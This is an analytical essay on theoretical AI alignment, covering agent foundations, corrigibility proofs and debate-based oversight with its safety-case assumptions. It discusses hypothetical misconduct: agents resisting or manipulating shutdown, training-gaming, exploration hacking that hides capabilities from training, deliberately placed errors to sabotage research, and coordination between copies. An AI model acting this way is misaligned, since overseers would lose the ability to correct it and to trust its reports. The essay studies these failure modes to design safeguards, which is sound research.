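Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended abstract work of this kind in his 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem". It is set in a world that has aircraft and powerful rockets but no calculus or theory of gravity. A researcher tries to work out how to fire a cannonball fast enough to circle the planet, which she imagines as a perfect sphere without an atmosphere. A sceptic objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, and that engineers will deal with steering once they have built the rocket.

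She replies that nobody can say, even in principle, where to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon. The cannonball problem is the simplest one that shows this confusion. More tests of engines and fuel wouldn't remove it, because the missing knowledge isn't about engines. Yudkowsky's equivalent question for AI is how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He thinks no one knows how, so the trouble can't just be that computers are too slow or networks too messy.

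The analogy explains well why someone might study unrealistic problems on purpose, but it doesn't show that minds resemble rockets. The researcher's approach works in the story because motion under gravity follows a few short equations, which the reader knows and the characters don't.

### Kosoy and Shah on extrapolation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who runs a programme she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, makes the narrower claim that experiments are useful, but nobody can extrapolate from them to new and dangerous conditions without theory. She argued this with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, in the comments on an essay by Paul Christiano. Christiano had proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. Shah liked this definition because it separates motives from competence and puts the urgent part of the problem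 under motives.

Kosoy found it too vague and too weak. For example, an AI system with good intentions might conclude that a hostile intelligence is simulating it, and then do something irreversible to please that intelligence. She proposed to specify a learning procedure, state formal assumptions about the world, and prove that under those assumptions the procedure has low regret by the user's own standards. She would judge whether the assumptions are realistic using other knowledge, from physics to machine learning experiments.

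Shah thought the assumptions would be the weak point. He described an engineer who proves that a bridge can withstand any force up to some limit, but didn't consider resonance when setting the limit, and the bridge collapses from it. He said that in a complicated world, people either prove nothing or prove something from assumptions that don't hold. Kosoy answered that a theory needs reasonable assumptions but not a list of every possible failure. Resonance follows from the equations for a simple oscillator, so a correct model covers it whether or not the designer has thought of it.

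They also disagreed about how much reasoning counts as theory. Shah said that he writes new programs successfully without proving theorems about them. Kosoy replied that programmers constantly use algorithms that somebody has proved correct, such as those for solving equations or tracking a moving object. She granted that she had made a sandwich that morning without mathematics. Shah asked why she trusted extrapolation about sandwiches but not informal extrapolation about AI risk. Kosoy decided that the answer deserved its own post. Earlier in the thread, she had said that the need for theory grows with the stakes and the strangeness of the task. Engineers can test the parts of a Mars spacecraft on Earth, but they need physics to know what those tests imply about Mars.

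Shah also argued that a rough method available now can be better than a rigorous one that may not be finished in time. Suppose someone has to say whether 21 coin flips will produce more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build and misreports each flip 1 percent of the time. Another is perfect, but has only a 50 percent chance of being finished in time. The first machine gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time. Trying to build the second gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, because one has to guess if it isn't ready. The comparison depends on the 1 percent error rate, however, and in hard cases nobody knows the corresponding figure. Kosoy later wrote that neither side had changed its view much, and that she favours empirical research but thinks people need theory to guide it and interpret its results.

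### Agents whose models leave out the true world

A theory of this kind would have to cover several things that standard learning theory assumes away. One is a learner whose hypotheses don't include the truth. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and shifts its belief towards those that predict best. The usual guarantees apply if one description on the list is correct. No real agent can have a list that includes the correct description, because the world contains the agent's own computer and other agents at least as complicated as it is.

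Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set. Suppose an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to represent. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all get the odd bits wrong has no guarantee of doing well. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the hypothesis "even bits are 0, odd bits could be anything". It then earns every point on the even bits and, by guessing at random, half the points on the odd bits, for an average of 75 percent.

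Under these guarantees, if the true world fits some hypothesis on the agent's list, the agent eventually does about as well as the best policy would in the worst world fitting that hypothesis. This is a much weaker requirement than having the true world itself on the list, but the guarantee is also weaker. If a hypothesis allows disasters that no policy can prevent, even the best policy's worst case is a disaster, so the guarantee doesn't rule one out.

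### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Standard learning theory also assumes that learners can recover from their mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example in which they can't. An agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it enters a state she calls a trap, where its reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both.

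Most earlier guarantees avoid the problem either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Episodic guarantees either reset the world after each episode or stop counting the damage from earlier ones. Algorithms with episodic guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, which may be acceptable in a video game but not in surgery.

Kosoy's solution is to give the agent an advisor, such as a human expert. At each step the agent can act or hand the choice to the advisor, and it sees what the advisor does. The advisor can be mediocre in other ways, but the theorem assumes that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and that in every state it has a probability above some number ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

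The agent begins with N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's habits. At regular intervals it picks one at random, with probability proportional to its credence in that hypothesis, and follows the policy that is best if the hypothesis is true. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

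Delegation is informative because it happens only when hypotheses disagree. With ε = 0.1, the chosen hypothesis gives the advisor more than a 10 percent chance of taking the action, and some rival gives it no chance. If the advisor takes the action once, that refutes the rival. If the advisor faces the same state 50 times and never takes the action, the chosen hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of at most about 0.5 percent, and the agent lowers its confidence in it. In the two-world example, a single delegation is enough.

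Kosoy proves that the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at most

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × H^(−1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly recoverable mistakes are, C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and H is the agent's horizon, roughly the number of steps it cares about. The number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). Making the horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on regret and doubles the number of times the agent may need to ask for help.

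To Kosoy's knowledge, this was the first regret bound for an agent that asks for help to avoid traps. The bound is still far from practical. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1, t = 0 and C = 1, it is at least 1, and so rules out nothing, unless the horizon exceeds 46 million steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, still a tiny number for descriptions of the world, the horizon has to exceed 10²⁰ steps. Kosoy expects that other versions of the bound are possible, for example in terms of the number of states.

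The assumptions are a bigger problem in hard cases. The hypotheses must include the truth, a requirement that infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid, and the agent must know the reward function, which RLHF is meant to learn. As with the quantilizer, safety comes from a person, in this case the advisor, who must never enter a trap. Even a one-in-a-million lapse breaks this condition. The advisor must also sometimes take the best action. If an AI system is valuable because it finds actions that people would take once in a trillion tries, then 1/ε is a trillion. That factor alone multiplies the regret bound by about 1,000 and the allowance for delegations by about a billion.

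### Accepting correction

If an advisor can't prevent every mistake, people need to be able to stop an AI system and change it. Soares and three colleagues studied this property formally in 2015 and called it corrigibility. An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it will achieve less of the goal once it is off. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, builds only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise does its task.

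The paper examined a proposal to make the agent indifferent to its shutdown button. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus that raises its expected utility to what it would expect if nobody pressed it. The agent then gains nothing by preventing the press. But suppose a project has an even chance of succeeding, worth 10, or failing, worth 0. If the agent doesn't influence the button, it expects 5. If it can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, the button stays unpressed only when the project succeeds. The agent then expects 10 when nobody presses the button, and the bonus gives it 10 when someone does. It therefore has a reason to get itself switched off whenever it receives bad news. It also has no reason to keep the button working or to build successors that obey it. The paper left the problem open because no proposal it considered met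 all the requirements.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, published a more positive result in 2025. He replaces the single reward with five separate ones, for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. He weights them so that each always outweighs all those after it. If the task can add at most 1 to the total and any act of disobedience subtracts 10, no success at the task can make up for disobedience. He proves exact corrigibility in a game with a single round. A second theorem bounds the probability of a violation for agents that act over many steps and create further agents. The bound holds when the five rewards are each learned to within a small mean squared error and the agent plans almost optimally.

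The design avoids having to balance a bonus carefully, because it gives obedience more weight. But the theorems assume that the five rewards measure the right things and that the agent plans to maximise them. Training-gaming would violate the second assumption. Mean squared error is also an average, so it can be low even when the error is large in a rare state, such as the first time an AI system could disable its off-switch unnoticed. Nayebi has separately proved lower bounds on the resources needed to achieve alignment, which bear on whether any guarantee could be adequate.

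### Whether agency has a crisp theory

All of this work assumes that a precise theory of agency is possible. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this assumption "realism about rationality" and questioned it. He suspected that intelligence is more like biological fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum exactly and use it to predict collisions. Biologists find fitness just as useful, but no short equation gives the fitness of an antelope, because it depends on so many details of the animal and its surroundings. If Ngo is right, theorems about ideal agents might be little help in understanding any system that people actually build.

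One reader answered with a story about early astronomers, which a critic of agent foundations later quoted. In the story, one group insists that planets move in circles, and another insists that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors find the laws of motion, while the second group has no way to make progress. Ngo replied that astronomy was a favourable case, and that someone studying what makes people happy or start-ups succeed learns more from experiments and experience than from elegant equations.

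In 2025 Ngo wrote that he now endorses something very close to the position he had criticised, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind doesn't settle the matter or affect the merits of his original argument. Nobody can show in advance that a theory of agents exists. The best evidence would be a partial theory that predicts something surprising about real agents.

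### The dispute over experiment

That demand is central to *Agent foundations* (August 2025), in which the researcher Alex Altair explained why he runs no experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and creating them to study them would be too dangerous. Existing models don't display the phenomenon he is studying. He thinks people already have enough experience of agents and lack only understanding, much as the theory of computation needed no experiments once someone had found the right definition.

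An anonymous critic replied to the essay that people need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. Most mathematics never finds a practical use, the critic argued, and people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. The critic said Altair could study humans, who are generally intelligent and partly agent-like, and current AI models, which are easy to test. A theory that applies to neither gives no reason to expect that it will apply to the first dangerous systems. The critic also thought that computation might be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition.

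Another commenter, aysja, listed ideas that began with thinking rather than experiments, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Turing's on computing machines, and noted that most experiments also come to nothing. The critic answered that such ideas gained their standing when scientists tested them. Altair then narrowed his claim, explaining that by experiments he had meant things like running code on neural networks. He said he constantly asks himself whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have one, and he said he would not be surprised to need a few more.

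Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which is hard to test because it concerns energies that no laboratory can reach. Altair answered that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. As an example, Cole Wyeth said he had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without special training, on data generated according to Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours short ones. The prediction apparently held, though Wyeth called the connection very loose.

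Altair is right that theory can come before experiment, but the theory must still be tested later, as his critic rightly says. The comparison with computing also supports his case less than he suggests. As one commenter pointed out, Turing was trying to solve a precise problem posed by the mathematician David Hilbert, whereas Altair writes that he is still working out which mathematical objects to study. Without a problem as definite as Turing's, it is harder for anyone, including the theorist, to tell progress from work that is elegant but irrelevant.

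### The distance from neural networks

Even a correct theory of agents might not apply to trained networks. The anonymous critic quoted Soares's own view that the first artificial minds will be a terrible mess, with no separate part containing the goal. If so, a theorem about agents with well-defined utility functions doesn't cover them. Soares can accept this and conclude that nobody should build such systems, but then the theory offers no way to make them safe.

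Kosoy hopes to close the gap from the other side, with theorems about what networks learn. She told Shah to imagine a theorem that a certain kind of network, trained in the usual way, efficiently learns every function in some large class. If "what a careful person would decide after a day's thought" belongs to that class and is safe in a defined sense, then a network trained to imitate such decisions is safe. Shah guessed that any such theorem would either require impossibly many examples or exclude most of what networks actually learn. Kosoy welcomed the guess because mathematicians could prove it wrong. Shah also expected to find at least one of the linking assumptions implausible.

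### What the field had delivered by 2026

MIRI's most admired result is probably logical induction, a 2016 method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the method's errors while risking only a limited amount. The result shows that an agent can reason sensibly about questions it lacks the time to settle, but the guarantee holds only in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow to run. Kosoy and Appel published regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners in 2025, so that programme now has theorems, though they apply to mathematical decision problems and not to language models. Together with the work on corrigibility, these results provide clearer concepts, several precisely stated obstacles and a few guarantees for idealised agents, but none of this work supports a claim about the safety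 of a deployed system.

MIRI has largely stopped working on this theory. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and its agent foundations team left later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some who stayed in the field have similar priorities. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that one more person would do more good by working to slow AI down than by joining the research, which its author continues because theory is what they do best. The people who had worked on the theory longest changed strategy mostly because they no longer expected it to arrive soon enough, which doesn't show that it is impossible.

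### What its holders say would suffice

Altair wants precise concepts of a corrigible agent and of a powerful optimiser that doesn't rapidly make itself more powerful, with theorems that would help engineers build such systems. Kosoy asks for a learning procedure with a proven bound on regret under assumptions that scientists in other fields find realistic. She would add formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the program matches the algorithm, to rule out bugs.

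Soares describes what competence would look like before anyone has a finished theory. Researchers would hand-write small programs that do parts of what only trained networks can do now, and they would predict a network's strange failures before finding them by trial and error. Several teams with such a record would have rival theories of what happens as systems grow. To get a licence to build a more capable system, a developer would need a full, detailed understanding of the current one, a good reason for needing the increase, and a solid argument that it would not be catastrophic. Since the theory might still fail at its first real use, Soares would give the system the least ambitious task that is worth the risk. An imperfect theory can be good enough for a limited task, as Newton's mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit.

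## The view that oversight procedures can be proved sound

Complexity theorists who work on oversight treat an AI system as a player in a game, without trying to define what an agent is, and ask whether the rules make answering honestly the best strategy. If they do, and training makes the system play well, it should answer honestly even when nobody can check the answer directly.

UK AISI's alignment team adopted this approach in 2025. In its research agenda, UK AISI argues that tests on current models may be too weak to establish safety and that full formal verification may be too hard. Pfau described full verification as a proof that a given model outputs only safe code, without hidden backdoors, on every possible input. An asymptotic guarantee lies between testing and full verification. Theorists prove that a training game rewards honesty once training has converged, and experimenters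 look for evidence that it did converge.

The team starts with honesty because people could ask an honest system whether a plan would do harm, while a deceptive one could hide whatever they need to know about its safety. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. UK AISI grants that honesty isn't enough, since an honest system can be wrong.

### The debate game of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets up debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.

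Their theorem belongs to computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists treat polynomial growth, such as the square or cube of the size, as manageable and exponential growth as unmanageable. In the theorem, the judge is a computer limited to polynomial time. A judge who reads a single written argument can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A judge who watches two perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

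Debate can let a judge decide questions whose written proofs would be too long to check. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within ten moves in a board game. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, a written proof may have to cover 30¹⁰ lines of play, about 600 trillion. In a debate, the system that answers "yes" plays White and the system that answers "no" plays Black. The judge watches one game and needs to know only the rules. If both sides play perfectly, White wins exactly when the answer is "yes".

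For ordinary questions, the debaters break a claim into subclaims, dispute one, and break that down in turn until they reach something the judge can check. For example, one system might write a large change to a program and another review it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, the author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, and the judge then has to check only the version number.

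Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels it saw. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. These results are encouraging, but the task is very different from a person judging an argument about software.

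The theorem assumes perfect play. To know which move wins, the honest player may have to search an exponentially large tree, which no real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption. In its protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that takes exponentially many. However, the debaters can no longer narrow the debate to one disputed point and must write out a complete argument that people could judge. In the software example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

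### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Theorists would like to keep the zooming in while giving debaters only realistic computing power. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater can break a false claim into subclaims so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had come up in debate experiments with people.

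Her example is a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows from the test that she is wrong. But he has to choose a range to dispute, then a smaller range within it, and so on. To keep choosing correctly, he would have to know a factor.

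Under the older rules, Bob loses if he can't point to the flaw. He could guess, but if there are ten subclaims at each step, six steps, and one flaw that could be anywhere, he would find it once in a million debates, so training would almost never reward him for being right. UK AISI concludes that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty unless someone solves this problem.

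### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) only requires Bob to give sensible probabilities, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob states probabilities for which of them are true.
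3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the rules compare Bob's earlier probability for a claim with what his new probabilities for its subclaims imply. Alice gains if the two disagree in the direction she predicted and loses if the disagreement goes the other way. In the last round, the rules compare Bob's probability with the human judgement. Alice also starts with a reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

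Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of being false, which is consistent with his belief that the main claim is false. Alice then has to pick a subclaim, and most likely she picks a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she does the same thing again, his next estimate is off by 0.01. Since her reward is proportional to his error, obfuscation earns her very little.

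Bob could use the same tactic to defeat honest arguments by casting a little doubt on every step. To prevent this, the theorem needs an assumption called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any distribution of errors in which each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and at every point the debate might reach.

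The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies did. Overturning 50 of those 200, chosen at random, leaves only 150 of 300, which is not a majority. Each favourable study then has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion fails every time, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps, as a mathematical proof does, is more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, chosen at random, each step fails with probability 1 in 10 and the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that debaters could hand mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program such as Lean and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

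Stability matters because Bob can hide a large lie in many small ones. With ρ = 2, if he understates a true claim by 0.4, he can stay consistent only if his estimate of some subclaim is off by at least 0.2, then one below it by 0.1, and so on. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round to cancel this shrinkage, so an honest Alice who always picks his worst estimate comes out ahead.

### The theorem

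Suppose that questions come from a fixed distribution, and that every claim splits into q subclaims, through d levels. The main theorem has two parts:

- Suppose Alice can answer all the subclaims correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and her breakdown is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then she has an honest strategy that, on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.
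- For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. This Bob is a circuit whose size is at most a constant times q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each part of the circuit may consult Alice.

A further theorem combines them. Let s be the standard payoff 1/ρ^(d+1). Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob responds to it. Suppose that Alice's subclaims are answerable on all but a fraction εs of questions and stable on all but a fraction εs, that η is εs, and that training has brought both players to within less than εs of what their best strategies would earn. Then Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. She would earn at least (1 − 2ε)s by being honest, and if she is wrong on a fraction w of questions she earns at most (1 − w)s plus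 three allowances of εs, so w must be below 5ε.

The second part of the main theorem holds even if stability fails. Without stability, Alice cannot reliably earn the standard payoff, and the protocol tends to reject her argument whether or not it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Developers could use Alice's average payoff to check whether training had worked, provided Bob was playing close to his best.

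These requirements are demanding. With ρ = 2, six levels, five subclaims at a time and ε = 0.001, Alice should be right at least 99.5 percent of the time, and ρ^(d+1) is 128. Alice may be unable to answer the subclaims on at most one question in 128,000, the same limit applies to instability, and both players must come within 1/128,000 of their best payoffs. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound on Bob's size is about 10¹⁷ × n. The paper calls his effort comparable to Alice's because it grows only polynomially for a fixed number of subclaims. A real Bob might not need to be nearly that large, and UK AISI lists reducing this bound among its open problems.

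The theorem also proves only that a good Bob exists. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever a test that uses Alice can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference, and it shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. But finding each correction requires the true answers, and obtaining those would take exponential computing power, so nobody can build Bob this way. UK AISI suspects that this exponential computation is unavoidable without further assumptions and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

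The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by limiting the chance of error in each subclaim separately. They are now co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026, more than a year after the first. Mathematics is supposed to work this way, but anyone who had based a safety decision on the theorem in the meantime would have relied on a faulty proof.

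### The four claims of a debate safety case

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets out what else would have to be true. They imagine a somewhat superhuman system that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy discusses research with developers but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

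1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. Playing the game that well means being correct except in a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim is mostly open. Theory shows that good players exist, and developers can see when the reward stops rising, but neither shows that training has reached the equilibrium the theorem describes.

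For the second, the sketch starts from an ideal process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. This would take far too much computation to run. Prover-estimator debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with a feasible amount, and the corrected theorem supports this under its assumptions. Nobody has proved that the ideal process finds the truth. Some of what a good researcher knows comes from long experience and may not break down into steps. A debater could also use one word in two senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks true but the conclusion is false. Older protocols with cross-examination catch this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

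Experiments bear mainly on this second claim, and as of May 2025 their results were mixed. Buhl and her co-authors cite several in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text that only the debaters could read. The improvement had not carried over to debates in which judges and debaters knew much the same things. Most of the experiments used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates with few levels, so they hardly tested the recursive protocols that the theorems describe.

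The developers support the third claim by continuing to train the system on debates about its own answers and actions. For the fourth, they rely on the offline data centre, the regular resets, and repeated debates about each finished paper. They use a paper only if it passes every debate.

Feakins and colleagues object to alignment safety cases in general. Safety engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers tend to write them as justifications after development is over. This objection is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which begins by choosing a setting and a training method. But the sketch covers the training game in more detail than what could go wrong in the data centre, and it works through only one of its three threats, research sabotage.

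### Exploration hacking

Training by trial and error can reinforce only what a system tries. In exploration hacking, a system exploits this by avoiding certain behaviour during training. A debater might be able to give a winning counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning of it. The reward then levels off, just as it would if the debater were playing its best. In the sketch, one model plays both sides, so it could hold back on both.

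Buhl and colleagues regard this as a major gap in their argument and say they don't know how to get robust guarantees against it. They suggest three partial checks. Developers could hold one player fixed and train the other to beat it. If the fixed player's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that both were already playing well, unless the other player is still holding back. Developers could also take many samples from a weaker model that they trust and pick the best, to estimate the minimum reward a capable system ought to find. Finally, they could search the network's internals for situations in which it would behave differently.

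An advantage of stating the problem this way is that developers wouldn't have to define scheming or detect it directly. They would only need to know whether the system was passing up reward. That question is well defined, though answering it helps only if the reward is right.

Learning theory might someday show that training converges, but existing proofs don't cover the kind of neural networks now in use. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving, Pfau and other researchers founded in 2026, says that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that it doesn't aim to prove any for neural networks. So even the people most committed to this approach don't expect a theorem about a deployed model. Resolution plans instead to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it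 can.

### Judges who share a mistake

In the theorem, the human judge is an oracle, a source of answers assumed to be correct. As in RLHF, the danger is mistakes that judges share, because debate would train Bob to predict them and Alice to exploit them. UK AISI points out that biases persist over time and across judges, so asking more judges may not help. The sketch also replaces most human judging with a model of the judges, which could misrepresent them or collude with the debaters.

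Researchers can measure some of this, for example by comparing judges' decisions with known answers in mathematics, or by testing whether a non-expert with an AI system's help can match an expert. UK AISI warns that tasks that allow such tests may be unusually easy to oversee.

The agency also has an idea for a theorem that assumes judges are wrong on some unknown small fraction of the questions they might be asked. A protocol could check whether mistakes on that fraction could reverse the final answer and, if so, report that it is uncertain. This is a weaker assumption than that judges err only at random, but someone would still have to estimate the fraction. One commenter on the research agenda doubted that the problem can be separated from alignment as a whole, because in a detailed enough model of human beings almost every error is systematic. I find this objection hard to dismiss for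 value judgements. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of the problem by limiting their system to factual questions about AI research.

### The errors that remain

Suppose that all of this works and guarantees that the system is wrong at most once in 1,000 answers. Standard learning theory treats such errors as if they fell at random, but a capable system might be able to choose where they fall. Say that 200 of a million answers determine whether a new model is safe to release. If errors fell at random at the maximum rate, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one of the 200 was wrong. A system that chose its errors could get all 200 wrong and still have an error rate of only 1 in 5,000, well within the guarantee.

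More training doesn't remove these errors. Let h be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions and ε the error rate. The sketch bounds the total harm by a constant times

h × k × √T + h × ε × T.

Averaged over all decisions, the first part shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the second stays at h × ε. With k = 10 and ε = 0.001, the second part overtakes the first after 100 million decisions. The bound is therefore useful only if h is small, as in a low-stakes setting.

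Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error and ask how many a system would need to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose that it needs 50 and that each run in the data centre involves 10,000 actions. If the system errs in 1 action in 1,000, the average run has 10 errors, too few for sabotage. But over 1,000 runs the system could make 10,000 errors, enough to put 50 into each of 200 runs and none into the rest. Their sketch relies on resets to stop different runs from coordinating, but they acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. The copies could do this through a fixed habit, such as sabotaging only papers on a certain subject.

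A system can also do harm without making errors. Many programs may satisfy a request, and a system could consistently choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. Pfau gives the example of a research assistant that gives only reasonable answers but steers its users away from one promising direction. A theorem showing that a system's answers are correct would not rule out this kind of harm. UK AISI is looking for methods that would force a system to choose among equally good answers in a way that serves no hidden purpose.

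For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on proposed actions before the system takes any of them. They also argue that, in practice, a proven low error rate should considerably increase confidence that the system isn't badly misaligned, and that the errors judges miss may tend to be less serious. Both claims are reasonable guesses about ordinary failures, but the second would be false if the system placed its errors deliberately.

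### The precedent of cryptography

UK AISI has tried to interest more theorists in these problems. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund of that name awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with money from governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Applications are closed, and the agency thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

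The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has a more ambitious plan, in which developers specify safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms that people can analyse before deployment. RESI argues that testing can find failures but cannot establish that important kinds of failure are absent. Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award and helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, founded RESI in 2026 with fellow cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start it.

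The main precedent for this view is encryption. For a long time, people invented codes, others broke them, and the inventors patched them. Then researchers worked out precise definitions of security and built schemes that met them under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI says these schemes have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of secure encryption in the early 1980s. In its usual form, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The definition covers attacks that nobody has thought of, and it applies whatever the messages are about. A proof of security then shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians have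 long failed to solve efficiently, such as one closely related to factoring.

The first difficulty for alignment is defining success. The debate theorem defines it as agreement with a process that consults human judges. This definition is precise, but such agreement is not the same as truth, let alone safety. UK AISI has suggested a definition of honesty that is closer in spirit to the cryptographers' game. Under this definition, Alice is honest if no small program that consults her can do much better than chance at telling her correct arguments from her incorrect ones. If Alice met this standard, she would not be hiding mistakes that she could recognise. The definition is still an initial guess, and no protocol has been proved to achieve it.

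The assumptions differ even more, because the difficulty of factoring stops the attacker in encryption but protects the dishonest debater in Barnes's example, where it keeps Bob from finding the flaw. Prover-estimator debate reverses this by using indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. Bob doesn't have to know the truth as long as Alice can't tell his estimates from it. This is the best evidence so far that cryptographers' methods can help with oversight, although the theorem still depends on stability, competent judges and successful training.

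Those three conditions would have to play the role that the difficulty of factoring plays in encryption, and they are poor substitutes. Factoring is the same problem for everyone, and anyone who can do it efficiently can prove it by publishing factors. When Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor quickly, cryptographers knew which schemes would fail and began to look for others. The assumption that training has converged is about one particular network, so developers would have to establish it again for each new model. An assumption about judges may hold for one subject and fail for another. If either assumption is false, there may be no visible sign until something goes wrong.

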